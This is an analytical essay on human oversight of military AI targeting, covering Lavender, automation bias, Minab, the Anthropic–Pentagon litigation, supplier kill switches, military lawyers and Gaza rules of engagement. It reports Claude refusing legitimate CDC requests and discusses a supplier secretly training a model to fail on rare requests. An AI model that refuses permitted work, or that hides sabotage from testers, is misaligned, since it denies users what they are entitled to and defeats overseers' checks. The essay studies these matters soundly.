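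Checking that each target was a man made some sense, because the armed groups have few women and a woman on the list was probably a mistake. But the check could not catch a man who was marked by mistake. +972 put Lavender's error rate at 10%, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024), and the people it wrongly marked included police officers, relatives of militants and men who shared a militant's name. Suppose it marks 1,000 people, 100 of them wrongly, and ten of those 100 are women (an invented figure). A perfect check for men removes the ten women and leaves 90 mistakes among 990 people, so the error rate falls from 10% to 9.1%. At 20 seconds per person, the officers would spend about five and a half hours on the check.

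The army did carry out a more serious check before it approved the lists. According to Abraham, staff examined a sample of several hundred targets by hand and found that about 90% belonged to armed groups. Commanders then knew roughly how many mistakes to expect across the whole system, but not which people had been wrongly listed, and the officers who approved individual strikes had no good way to find out.

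The Israeli military replied that the computer's data is only advisory and that humans make the key decisions. It also told the Guardian that its analysts must examine each target independently. This doesn't completely contradict the officers' account, because an army can require an independent examination while a busy officer spends 20 seconds on it. Testimony from six anonymous officers isn't enough to establish how common that was, but timestamps from the approval software could show it if the army published them.

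A commander can reasonably approve a strike in twenty seconds if an analyst has spent a day on the file and the commander only needs to confirm that nothing has changed. The trouble with Lavender, if the officers are right, is that nobody was required to do the longer review at any stage.

### How readily do people accept a machine's advice?

Lieutenant Colonel Patricia Brennan of the US Air Force argues in The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* that analysts must know when to question what a machine recommends. Experiments suggest this is hard even for people who have the right answer in front of them. Psychologists call the tendency to accept a machine's advice too readily "automation bias."

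Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, had students monitor gauges in a simple flight simulator. Some of them also had an automated aid, which was usually right but occasionally missed an event or recommended the wrong action. The gauges were always right, and the students knew it. Students with the aid responded correctly to only 59% of the events it missed, compared with 97% of the same events for students without it. When the aid recommended something that the gauges contradicted, students followed the recommendation about 65% of the time.

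In a more recent experiment that comes closer to a strike, Holbrook and colleagues asked more than 500 people to play drone operators (*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, 2024). Participants saw a rapid series of pictures marked as enemies or civilians, then had to recall how one of them was marked and decide whether to fire. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, people usually reversed their decision, and their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%, no better than chance. The pictures went by so fast that people had good reason to doubt their memory and consider advice, but they gave a lot of weight to advice that was random.

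For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to tell friendly aircraft from hostile ones, with advice from either a human analyst or an AI. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. People who knew a little relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those who knew the most. A one-day course on AI might therefore make some officers worse at checking it, although the study compared people with different backgrounds and didn't test a course.

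These participants were not officers deciding on real strikes. Officers have more training and more to lose, which could make them more careful, but they also have superiors waiting for an answer. None of the three experiments compared short reviews with long ones. Americans for Responsible Innovation says that automation bias gets worse when people have less time, which is plausible because reading a gauge takes longer than accepting advice. The students with the gauges show that people can also ignore good information right beside the advice.

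The bias also appears outside the laboratory. Torpey (2026), in *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike*, mentions a special operations analyst whose chatbot invented a cargo of nuclear weapon components on a Chinese-flagged ship bound for Iran. US forces nearly boarded the ship.

### The Patriot shootdowns

The Patriot air-defence system used conventional software, not modern AI, but its crews in the 2003 Iraq war had the same job as someone supervising an AI weapon today. On 23 March a battery shot down a British Tornado jet, killing both crew members. Before the end of the month, an American F-16 pilot whose instruments warned of a hostile radar fired at it and hit a Patriot battery. On 2 April another Patriot missile killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18.

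The system had classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars, and had received no friendly signal from it. The operator was nominally in control but, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation, "functioned as a witness". The group says the crew had under ten seconds to decide, but the British Ministry of Defence's inquiry found that they had about a minute. The inquiry also found that the battery's communications equipment had not yet arrived, which limited what the crew could learn from other units.

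If the inquiry is right about the minute, the crew had time to notice an error but little information that would have revealed it. The symbol on the screen indicated a threat, and the missing friendly signal seemed to confirm it. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, concluded in 2005 that Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that the army had trained operators to trust the software. That approach makes sense against a barrage of ballistic missiles, when hesitation could kill many people. But Iraq fired few missiles, while allied aircraft flew thousands of sorties, so a track was much more likely to be a friend than the crews had been trained to expect.

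### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the Iran war, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. Death counts differ. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, gives 156 civilians, 120 of them children, and Torpey gives at least 123 children. A United Nations mission counted 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 teachers died.

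The building had once been part of a neighbouring base of the Revolutionary Guards, Iran's most powerful military force, and American databases still listed it that way. ProPublica reports that maps had marked it as a school since at least 2013. A Washington Post analysis of satellite images, carried in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), found that the building got separate entrances between mid-2015 and early 2016. By 2018, images showed a football pitch and brightly painted walls. The school had a website and appeared on Google Maps.

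One American analyst did notice changes at the site and recorded them in 2019, but in a system that wasn't connected to the military's main targeting database, so the note never reached the people who planned the strike. Torpey takes this from Bloomberg, whose reporting is the fullest public account of the Pentagon's unreleased investigation. Officials involved in the investigation described three failures: bad intelligence, outdated satellite images and too much reliance on Maven.

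Staff fed the site into Maven along with other candidates, and Maven returned it as a recommended target for the first day. Target-list work that had once taken hours now took minutes. Some people at Central Command expected Maven to flag old records or contradictions in the intelligence, though it is unclear why. An officer who believes the software has already looked for old records has less reason to look for them. If neither the officers nor Maven looked, the file went through two stages without a check of its age.

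Three of CNN's sources said that the platform for developing targets contained alerts to re-verify old intelligence, and that staff repeatedly ignored them for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. This is hard to reconcile with users waiting for a warning that never came, though the alerts may have been in a different part of the system, or different people may have seen them. Better software would help users who never got a warning, but it might not help those who ignored one.

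Palantir, which builds Maven, told Bloomberg that there is no evidence its software failed, and that the company is not responsible for the data fed into it or for spotting flaws in the intelligence. Two people who know its Pentagon contracts said the government is mainly responsible for the quality of the data. After the strike, Palantir added features that recheck the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies, and these have reportedly caught some anomalies. Palantir may be right about what its contract requires, but the new features suggest that the software could have done more.

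How far AI was to blame is still in dispute. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* puts the responsibility on people. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude doesn't directly create targets but works with Maven to identify points of interest. David Petraeus, the retired general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. People had entered the wrong label for the school years earlier, and Maven helped turn it into a strike much faster. None of the accounts suggests that an AI system mistook a picture of the school for a barracks.

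American forces had made this kind of mistake without AI. In 1999 they bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because of flawed intelligence, killing three people. According to TRT World, George Tenet, then director of the CIA, told Congress that database maintenance had suffered because the workforce was "spread thin".

The UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. Anzalone (2026) reports in *UN Report* that the mission rejected the possibility that the missiles had been meant for the base next door. The mission concluded that the United States had aimed at the school building while aware of a substantial risk that it was civilian, and that the failure to verify it "went beyond mere negligence". An outdated label alone would support a finding of carelessness. If CNN's sources are right that warnings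 were ignored, the finding of recklessness would be much easier to defend.

The Pentagon had still not published its findings by 26 November, almost nine months after the strike. Its investigators had concluded by March that the United States was responsible, according to two officials cited in The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026). President Trump nonetheless blamed Iran that month, and later said he didn't think anybody would ever be able to say what happened. Members of Congress demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026). In October, Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg story that Hegseth's advisers were holding back a nearly finished report until after the elections of 3 November. The Pentagon's last public position was that the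 incident remains under investigation. Everything known about the causes therefore comes from anonymous officials, some of whom may want to shift the blame to another office or to a contractor.

### Would more time have saved the school?

Bloomberg's sources say the pace of the opening attack left less time for additional confirmations. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that operators now have an "exceedingly small" window to review targets, and that mistakes will follow.

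But an officer who had spent an extra hour reading the same file would probably have approved the same strike. The file listed the building as belonging to the Revolutionary Guards, and the old images were consistent with that. Semafor points out that reviewers with outdated information had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared current satellite photos with older ones. Larry Lewis, the former Pentagon adviser who studied civilian casualties in Syria, told O'Connor that such deaths "often came from false assumptions that go unchallenged".

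Fresher data would have helped more, though the United States already had some. It had the images and the analyst's note, but nobody had both the job of comparing them with the target list and the time to do it. If comparing one target with a current image and a public map takes ten minutes (an invented figure), checking 1,000 targets takes 167 hours, or about a week for four people. Planners had been developing potential targets in Iran for several years, according to Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*, so they could have found a week to check the older entries. They would have had less time to check the hundreds of sites added in the weeks before the war.

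The military once employed people for this. ProPublica reports that the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams would have mapped schools and hospitals months in advance and updated the no-strike list. Their numbers fell by about 90% under the Trump administration, and Central Command's team went from ten people to one, though a handful of posts were refilled for the Iran campaign. According to Torpey, nobody from these teams reviewed the Minab site before the launch. It is still unclear whether the school was on the no-strike list.

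Time mattered at Minab mostly in the weeks before the strike, not in the final minutes. A commander who slows the final approval without changing what the approver can see will probably get the same decision, just later.

### A minimum of five seconds

Americans for Responsible Innovation bases its proposed five-second pause before an attack partly on a standard model of situational awareness, in which a person must perceive what is there, then understand what it means, before they can predict what will happen next. It also relies on the studies of drivers taking back control from automated cars, in which the drivers' understanding kept improving for up to about seven seconds.

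The comparison is generous, because a driver who looks up sees the road itself, while an officer at a screen sees what the software displays. The group's evidence for an upper bound is weaker still. It cites research in which soldiers got worse at telling friends from enemies when position updates arrived about ten seconds late. That experiment measured the harm from old information, not from pausing to think.

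If China or Russia fields weapons that fire at machine speed, an American force that has to wait five seconds may lose the exchange of fire. The group accepts that too long a delay would be a disadvantage, so its rule allows waivers and exempts defences against incoming munitions, such as Trophy, which takes milliseconds to stop a rocket aimed at a tank. The group also points out that American systems already operate with delays from slow data links, and that Aegis and Patriot give their supervisors a few seconds to step in.

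This reply is convincing for most targets. Five seconds is 3% or 4% of the two or three minutes available for counterfire against artillery, and it is negligible in planning an air strike. The reply is less convincing for a fight between two drone swarms, where the targets are vehicles rather than munitions and both sides are shooting. The waiver would have to cover such a fight, and a commander who expects one will ask for the waiver in advance.

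A bigger problem is that a five-second minimum rules out almost none of the bad reviews. The Israeli officer who spent 20 seconds on each target would have satisfied it, and presumably the Minab strike would have too. The group calls its number a floor and expects commanders to set longer times where civilians are close by, but an officer under pressure could easily treat the legal minimum as the normal amount.

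The rule also measures waiting time rather than attention. If software recommends 100 targets at once and one operator approves them all five seconds later, every approval complies with the rule, but the operator has spent an average of a twentieth of a second on each target. A better rule would limit how many approvals one person may give in an hour. A limit of 20, for example, would leave an average of three minutes for each, though nobody knows yet whether three minutes is enough.

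### Planting errors to see who catches them

An army could test whether fast checks work by putting files with known errors into the stream of targets and counting how many its reviewers catch. Airports already test their staff this way, with software that inserts pictures of guns and bombs into X-rays of real bags.

The test should begin in an exercise, with no weapons attached. Staff take genuine files and change one fact in some of them, so that a school carries the label of a barracks. The software gives each file to a reviewer at random, with a limit of 20 seconds, two minutes or ten minutes. To separate the effect of time from the effect of data, half of the altered files include a current satellite image that reveals the error and half include only an old one. The results might look like this (all the numbers are invented):

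| Time for each file | Errors caught with a current image | Errors caught with an old image only |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 15% | 1% |
| 2 minutes | 55% | 3% |
| 10 minutes | 85% | 8% |

With these results, an army that gave its reviewers more time but no new images would waste most of that time. If reviewers caught 80% of the errors in 20 seconds when they had a current image, the critics of fast approval would be wrong about speed, and the army should spend its money on fresher data. If reviewers with ten minutes and a current image still missed most of the errors, more time and fresher data would not be enough, and automation bias would be a likely cause. The army could test for that by giving some reviewers the same files without the machine's recommendation.

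The altered files have to be rare, because reviewers who meet an error in every other file will look much harder than they would in a war. Wolfe and colleagues found in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005) that people looking for objects in cluttered pictures missed 7% of them when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. But the rarer the errors, the more files the test needs. A hundred altered files in each of the six groups would give catch rates accurate to within about ten percentage points. If one file in 50 is altered, that takes 30,000 files and about 2,060 hours of review, or ten people working for about five weeks. A force that plans to approve thousands of strikes can spare that much time.

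Testers would also have to count how many valid targets the reviewers refuse, since a reviewer who refuses every target catches every error. They should also keep changing the kinds of error in the test, or reviewers will learn to look for only one kind, such as a school marked as a target.

Once the exercise works, a headquarters could plant a few errors during real operations, when people are tired and commanders are impatient. This is riskier, because an altered file that slips past the reviewer could reach a weapon. The software would have to withdraw the file automatically as soon as the reviewer answers, and the target should be fictitious, with coordinates in empty desert in case the withdrawal fails.

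Commanders could then see how much accuracy they give up for speed. Suppose one proposal in a hundred is wrong and a headquarters handles 1,000 a day. At the invented catch rates for a current image, reviewers who took ten minutes per proposal would miss one or two wrong targets a day, and reviewers who took 20 seconds would miss eight or nine.

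## Who can refuse a use and be obeyed

A reviewer who notices that a target is a school has to object, and someone has to act on the objection. Whether that happens depends on what the reviewer can see, whether they can stop the use, and what they risk by objecting. An AI supplier knows its model but may not know how a military is using it. A military lawyer may be watching the target on live video, but works for the people who want to strike it.

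### What Anthropic can see on a classified network

Anthropic's lawsuits against the Pentagon produced unusually detailed evidence about what a supplier can control. Once the company delivers Claude to the Pentagon or a main contractor for classified work, it can't "access, alter, or shut down" the model or see what users ask it, according to a sworn declaration by Thiyagu Ramasamy, who runs its public-sector business. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out this evidence in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

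Anthropic also can't patch a deployed model like ordinary software. It has to train a replacement, which the cloud provider and the Pentagon test before anyone may use it for operations. Anthropic doesn't run or supervise those tests. The military version has a monitor that scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic can't read the scores and the monitor can't block anything.

The government didn't rebut this. It conceded that Claude was no riskier to national security than any other "black box" AI model.

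The evidence was a good defence against the charge that Anthropic might switch Claude off during a war. But it also means that the company can't check whether the Pentagon is keeping to their contract. If an officer used Claude for mass surveillance, Anthropic would find out only if someone told it. Anthropic told the appeals court in its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) that it can influence the Pentagon's use of its models "only prior to operational deployment". On classified networks, then, Anthropic, the strictest of the AI suppliers, can refuse to sell a model or train it to refuse certain tasks, but can't intervene once the model is deployed.

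### Why the appeals court was not reassured

The absence of a kill switch did not persuade the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority said that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and that the Pentagon can't rely on AI systems "trapped in amber". Models go out of date within months, so the Pentagon will want the next version, which Anthropic could train to refuse more.

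Both sides can be right because they are talking about different times. Anthropic can't stop a strike tonight, but it could deliver a model next spring that declines to help plan one. The Pentagon would have to detect those refusals in testing, which is much easier if the supplier discloses them. If Anthropic announces that Claude won't control weapons, testers can give it 1,000 weapon-control tasks and count the refusals. If a supplier secretly trained a model to fail on one request in 10,000, a test of 1,000 random requests would have about a 10% chance of revealing this. Raising that chance to 95% would take about 30,000 requests.

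Emil Michael, the undersecretary who negotiated with Anthropic, worried about hidden changes and wrote in a memo that the Pentagon would be operating "a black box controlled by a hostile party". Lin found nothing in the government's record to explain why its own tests would miss such changes. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that Judge Neomi Rao said at the appeal hearing, "this is a fundamental black box". Any other AI supplier could also hide something in a model, so her remark is a reason to be careful with all of them.

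In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that restrictions built into Claude had stopped it from performing tasks for government users "on more than one occasion". In 2025, for example, Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial model. Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem, and Lin saw no sign that the agency was unhappy with the result. The episode reveals little about a model trained for intelligence agencies, but it shows that a built-in refusal can block a legitimate user, and a unit in combat can't wait for a fix as easily as a health agency can.

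Katsas also described the "constitution", a set of principles that Anthropic trains Claude to follow. According to *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an article in the California Law Review, Anthropic has acknowledged that the constitution doesn't govern military deployments. If so, part of the court's description fits the public version of Claude better than the version the Pentagon was using.

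### The question about the Maduro raid

The court papers contain two accounts of a question someone at Anthropic asked Palantir about Claude's part in the January 2026 raid to capture Nicolás Maduro. Michael said that an Anthropic executive had questioned whether the use was proper, even though the contract clearly permitted it. He wrote that this raised "material doubts" about whether Anthropic would make its software stop working. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding. Nobody disputes that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon before the blacklisting that the company had no objection to the use.

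The record Lin examined doesn't show what the executive was worried about. The executive may have doubted that Claude was good enough for the job, or that the job was legal or moral. Michael didn't identify anything Anthropic had done to stop the use.

Katsas nevertheless described a dispute over an "ongoing overseas military operation" that left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform as needed. The raid was over within hours, so if the question came afterwards, as Albergotti reported, it couldn't have put the raid at risk, though it could still have made officials nervous about the next one.

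A supplier that can't see prompts has few ways to learn how a military used its model, apart from asking a contractor. When one supplier asked, the Pentagon treated the question as a reason for distrust, which gives other suppliers a good reason not to ask.

### What refusing cost Anthropic

On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Amodei three days to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. If Amodei refused, Hegseth would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. Lin pointed out that Hegseth was threatening to treat the company as both essential and a danger to national security.

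Anthropic refused, and on 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. In early March he formally designated it a supply-chain risk under two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge each designation in a different court.

| | Section 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
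|---|---|---|
| Passed | 2010 | 2018 |
| Who might pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a national security system, maliciously add an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage an IT product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Court | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
| Ruling | Designation unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Designation upheld 2 to 1, 25 September 2026 |

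Lin ruled that the 2010 law is about covert sabotage, whereas Anthropic had argued openly over a contract. She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had not given the company a chance to respond first. Some of the best evidence was an email Michael sent Amodei on 4 March, the day after the date on the designation. Writing about the contract they were still negotiating, he said, "I think we are very close here". The government conceded that Hegseth had no legal basis for barring contractors from all business with Anthropic.

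The 2018 law is broader. Katsas read "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging, operating or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to allow it, according to *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) by CCIA, a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court. Neither definition requires a bad motive, so a supplier that openly enforces limits on its product can count as a risk. Katsas had no reason to doubt that Anthropic had "noble intentions", but thought they were irrelevant.

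The two courts agreed more about the statutes than their results suggest. Bot Mutiny reports that the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition. But Lin thought the government was retaliating against Anthropic's speech, while Katsas thought it had excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term.

Judge Karen Henderson argued in dissent that a verb listed alongside "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce" should cover only subversive and deceptive acts, not a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of restrictions. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, also thinks Congress had a narrower threat in mind than the majority's dictionary definition covers.

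Henderson's reading seems more natural. Many software licences restrict how customers may use the product, and it would be odd if openly enforcing such a restriction made a supplier resemble a saboteur. But the majority has a practical point: Claude reached the Pentagon through many contractors, so cancelling Anthropic's own contract would not have removed Claude. The court accepted that Hegseth could make a "clean break" instead of investigating every contractor's use. The claim that the matter was too urgent for advance notice is harder to accept, since he had also ordered Anthropic to keep serving the military for up to six months.

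Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not announced a decision by 20 November, and this designation stands for now. Morse (2026) predicted that day, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, that the court would probably agree to a rehearing. The full court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

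Anthropic told Lin that the full set of measures could cost it 50% to 100% of its revenue from defence contractors and related clients, and reduce its total 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. The company's forecasts include the effect of a boycott that the government no longer defends. More than 100 business customers had contacted it with concerns. When the appeals judges refused to suspend the designation in April, they described a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

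Even a complete victory in court would only protect Anthropic from punishment for refusing. Lin accepted that the Pentagon may still choose any AI company it likes.

### Two suppliers that could switch something off

Microsoft and SpaceX had more power than Anthropic because they ran the services their military customers used. Microsoft was slow to discover a use it objected to. SpaceX could act almost immediately, but its decisions were much harder for anyone else to check.

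In August 2025, the Guardian, +972 and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call reported that Unit 8200, Israel's electronic spying agency, was storing recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Much of the data was in the Netherlands. Intelligence sources said the calls had helped officers choose bombing targets in Gaza. Microsoft's terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians, but the system had been running since 2022. In May 2025, the company had said that a review found no evidence that the Israeli military had used its technology to harm people in Gaza.

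Microsoft didn't know what the recordings were, partly because it promises customers not to look at their data. After the Guardian's story appeared, Microsoft investigated using its own business records, which showed, for example, how much storage the Israeli defence ministry was using. On 25 September, seven weeks after the story, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, announced that the company had disabled some of the cloud storage and AI services used by a unit of the ministry. Smith acknowledged that the Guardian had relied on sources that Microsoft could not use.

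By then Unit 8200 had probably moved the recordings. The Guardian reported that the data left the Netherlands within days of the first story and that, according to intelligence sources, the unit planned to put it on Amazon's cloud. Amazon and the Israeli military did not confirm this. The unit lost some useful tools and had to move a huge archive because Microsoft refused, but there's no evidence that the refusal ended the surveillance. Microsoft kept its other business with the Israeli military, so it lost far less by refusing than Anthropic did.

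SpaceX can choose where Starlink, its satellite internet service, works. In September 2022, Ukraine wanted to attack Russian warships near Sevastopol, in occupied Crimea, with sea drones that used Starlink. Walter Isaacson wrote in his 2023 biography of Elon Musk that Musk had ordered engineers to turn off coverage near the coast. Musk answered that coverage there had never been on, and that he had refused an emergency request to enable it. Isaacson accepted the correction.

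Musk said he didn't want SpaceX to be complicit in a major act of war. He later added that American sanctions stopped him from enabling Starlink in Crimea without government approval, and that he would have done it if the president had ordered him to. By that account, an elected official could still have made the final decision, although Ukraine's commanders had to plan around a businessman's answer.

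A second case is more troubling, if it happened. Reuters reported in July 2025 that Musk had ordered a cut in coverage during a Ukrainian counteroffensive in autumn 2022, including in parts of the Kherson region. According to the report, troops lost contact with each other, drones lost their connection and artillery units struggled to aim. SpaceX called the report inaccurate. A supplier can't tell from a terminal's location alone whether a unit is using it to fire at a bridge or to evacuate the wounded, and cutting off the area stops both.

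The Pentagon responded to its dependence on SpaceX by buying more control. In 2023 it agreed to pay for Starlink in Ukraine, and the New York Times reported that the deal let it decide where several hundred new terminals would work. A military that has lost a service during an operation will try to prevent the supplier from cutting it off again.

### Lawyers who can see the strike

A military lawyer in an operations centre can see the operation, which Anthropic and Microsoft could not. Commanders are usually reluctant to ignore legal advice, but that reluctance is a much weaker safeguard if lawyers expect to lose their jobs for giving unwelcome advice.

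Federal law forbids Pentagon officials from interfering with the independent legal advice of the top uniformed lawyers in the Army, Navy and Air Force, but it doesn't guarantee that those lawyers keep their jobs. In February 2025 Hegseth removed the heads of the Army and Air Force legal corps and sought a new head for the Navy's, whose previous chief had retired. He told reporters that he didn't want lawyers who would be "roadblocks" to the president's orders, and that the officers he was replacing weren't well suited to their jobs.

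A defence secretary needs legal advisers he trusts, and an overcautious lawyer can get soldiers killed. But Hegseth didn't identify a lawful order that the dismissed officers had obstructed, so other military lawyers had to guess what would count as a roadblock. The safest guess is any advice that stops an operation. Outsiders can't tell how many of them have softened their advice since.

The US strikes on boats in the Caribbean and the eastern Pacific were an early test of what happens when a lawyer objects. They began on 2 September 2025 and had killed more than 100 people by the end of the year. The administration says the boats carried drugs and that the United States is in an armed conflict with the cartels behind them. Many legal experts reject this and regard the killings as murder, because the authorities should ordinarily arrest suspected drug smugglers as criminals.

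NBC News reported in November 2025 that the senior military lawyer at Southern Command, which oversees US operations in Latin America, had raised concerns in August, before the first strike, that the strikes could amount to extrajudicial killings. More senior officials overruled him, including lawyers at the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, whose opinions bind the executive branch. According to the Washington Post, the office's opinion also said that troops who took part would not be exposed to prosecution later.

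The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, denied that any Pentagon lawyer who knew about the operations had raised concerns about their legality with lawyers in the chain of command. He said military and civilian lawyers at every level had approved the strikes. His denial and NBC's report can't both be right unless he was using a narrow definition of a "concern" or of who knew about the operations.

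If NBC is right, the lawyer had the relevant expertise and objected to a whole class of operations weeks before the first strike. The objection failed because officials in Washington had the authority to reject it, not because it came too late. That isn't improper in itself, since a colonel can be wrong and someone has to settle legal disagreements. But the office that settled this one works for the president who wanted the strikes, and its opinion was classified. The public learned of the objection more than two months after the killing began.

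The Pentagon has also cut its civilian-harm teams, by 90% according to ProPublica. The teams' maps of schools and hospitals could give lawyers better reasons to object. Congress had written a centre for preventing civilian harm into law in 2022, and the military had built up specialist teams at its commands before the cut.

Hegseth generally defends such changes by arguing that earlier leaders restricted soldiers too much. In a speech to generals and admirals in September 2025, he promised an end to "politically correct and overbearing rules of engagement". The Pentagon can also point out that commanders remain legally responsible for protecting civilians, with or without a specialist team. But cutting analysts who check maps mainly makes commanders less likely to learn who is in a target building, and doesn't give soldiers more freedom to fire at the enemy.

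### When a refusal counts

A supplier's refusal is most likely to work before delivery. The supplier can turn down the contract, or train the model to refuse a task and tell the customer so. After delivery, it needs to run the service itself, as Microsoft and SpaceX did, and have a way to find out about forbidden uses. On a classified network, the Pentagon could give Claude's existing risk scores to an inspector general, who would tell the supplier of any breach of its terms without revealing the operation. This would be slower than a kill switch but faster than waiting three years for a newspaper to report the breach.

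The effect of a refusal also depends on the customer's alternatives. Unit 8200 could apparently move its data within days, but Ukrainian troops couldn't replace Starlink during a battle. A sole supplier that can cut off an army should therefore have to state its limits in advance and be barred from adding new ones during an operation.

A military lawyer mainly needs protection after objecting. The services' top lawyers could have fixed terms, and a secretary could dismiss them early only for stated reasons that Congress can examine. A commander who wants to proceed against legal advice could also be required to ask a higher commander, who would consult a different lawyer. If there were no time, the commander could go ahead and explain the decision in writing afterwards.

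Neither rule would have stopped the boat strikes, because the objection had already reached top officials. A report to Congress might have helped. Congress could require the Pentagon to notify the armed services committees within, say, 30 days whenever officials overrule a senior military lawyer on whether an operation is lawful. This wouldn't delay the operation, and the committees could hear the objection while they still had time to cut off funding.

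Having both a supplier and a lawyer check a use of AI doesn't help much if the same official can punish both of them. Hegseth removed the top military lawyers in 2025 and blacklisted Anthropic a year later. A company and a colonel may object to a use for very different reasons, but both now know they could be punished for it.

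## Do limits set in advance hold, and how can the three be combined?

Limits approved in advance don't depend on a lawyer or a supplier objecting at the right moment. But the people who set the limits can also change them, as the Israeli military did within hours of the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, which killed about 1,200 people.

### How Israel raised its limits in Gaza

The fullest account is a New York Times investigation from December 2024. According to Country News, the newspaper interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials, including more than 25 who had helped to choose or check targets. The investigation found that Israel's military let mid-ranking officers approve strikes that might kill up to 20 civilians, on a wide range of targets, as The Nightly's *Israel loosened rules of engagement at start of Gaza war* reports.

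In earlier wars with Hamas, the air force could often strike only if it expected no civilian deaths. Officers could sometimes risk five deaths, and rarely ten, according to The Jerusalem Post's summary of the investigation. The new order also let forces attack fighters at home among their relatives, whereas before they had waited until a fighter was alone outside.

+972 Magazine had published similar numbers in April 2024. Two of its sources said the army allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for every junior Hamas member that Lavender marked, according to the copy of the article in the AI Incident Database. The army several times authorized more than 100 civilian deaths for a battalion or brigade commander. In 2014 the accepted figure was one civilian for a senior militant, according to Tal Mimran, a former legal adviser to the Israeli military cited in an article in the NZ Herald. Accounts of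 the older limits don't match exactly, but all give figures far below 20.

Mid-ranking officers could therefore decide alone on strikes that their predecessors might not have been allowed to carry out at all. Country News reports that the high command approved the strikes that endangered about 100 people, and that the military also removed a daily limit. Firstpost's *Israeli military loosened rules of engagement at start of Gaza war* reports that commanders tightened the rules again from November 2023, though not to the pre-war level.

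The military acknowledged to the Times that its rules had changed after 7 October, but said its forces had consistently used lawful means and methods. A senior officer explained that the leadership believed Israel faced an existential threat. Such a threat is a serious reason to accept more risk when attacking the people who could carry it out, but a much weaker reason to accept 20 deaths to kill a junior fighter, whose death would hardly reduce the threat.

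### Did the limits fail, or were they simply wide?

In Gaza, the leaders who set the limits mostly made them wide. An officer who approved a strike expecting 18 civilian deaths was acting within the order. This is strong evidence that a frightened leadership can loosen limits overnight. The accounts don't describe a force that widely ignored its limits, so they are poor evidence that soldiers disobey them.

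The system did fail in one respect. The limits applied to the number of deaths that officers expected, but some of the automated systems often miscounted the other people in a building, according to Fortune (2024), citing +972. If the estimate is 12 but 35 people are inside, a limit of 20 would still allow the strike.

A limit on each strike also does not cap the total number of civilians killed. A thousand strikes, each within a limit of 20, could kill 20,000 civilians. AI makes this worse because it can propose a thousand junior fighters as targets as easily as ten. A daily limit is the obvious remedy, but the military removed the one it had.

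It's hard to say how many people died because of the looser limits. Airwars' *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians* counts 136 strikes that each killed at least 15 people. Just Security lists other possible causes: Hamas hides among civilians, and its tunnels run beneath homes, schools and hospitals. Israel also dropped more bombs in the first six days than the American-led coalition dropped on Islamic State in any month. But the number of bombs depended partly on the limits, since a stricter limit would have ruled out some of those strikes.

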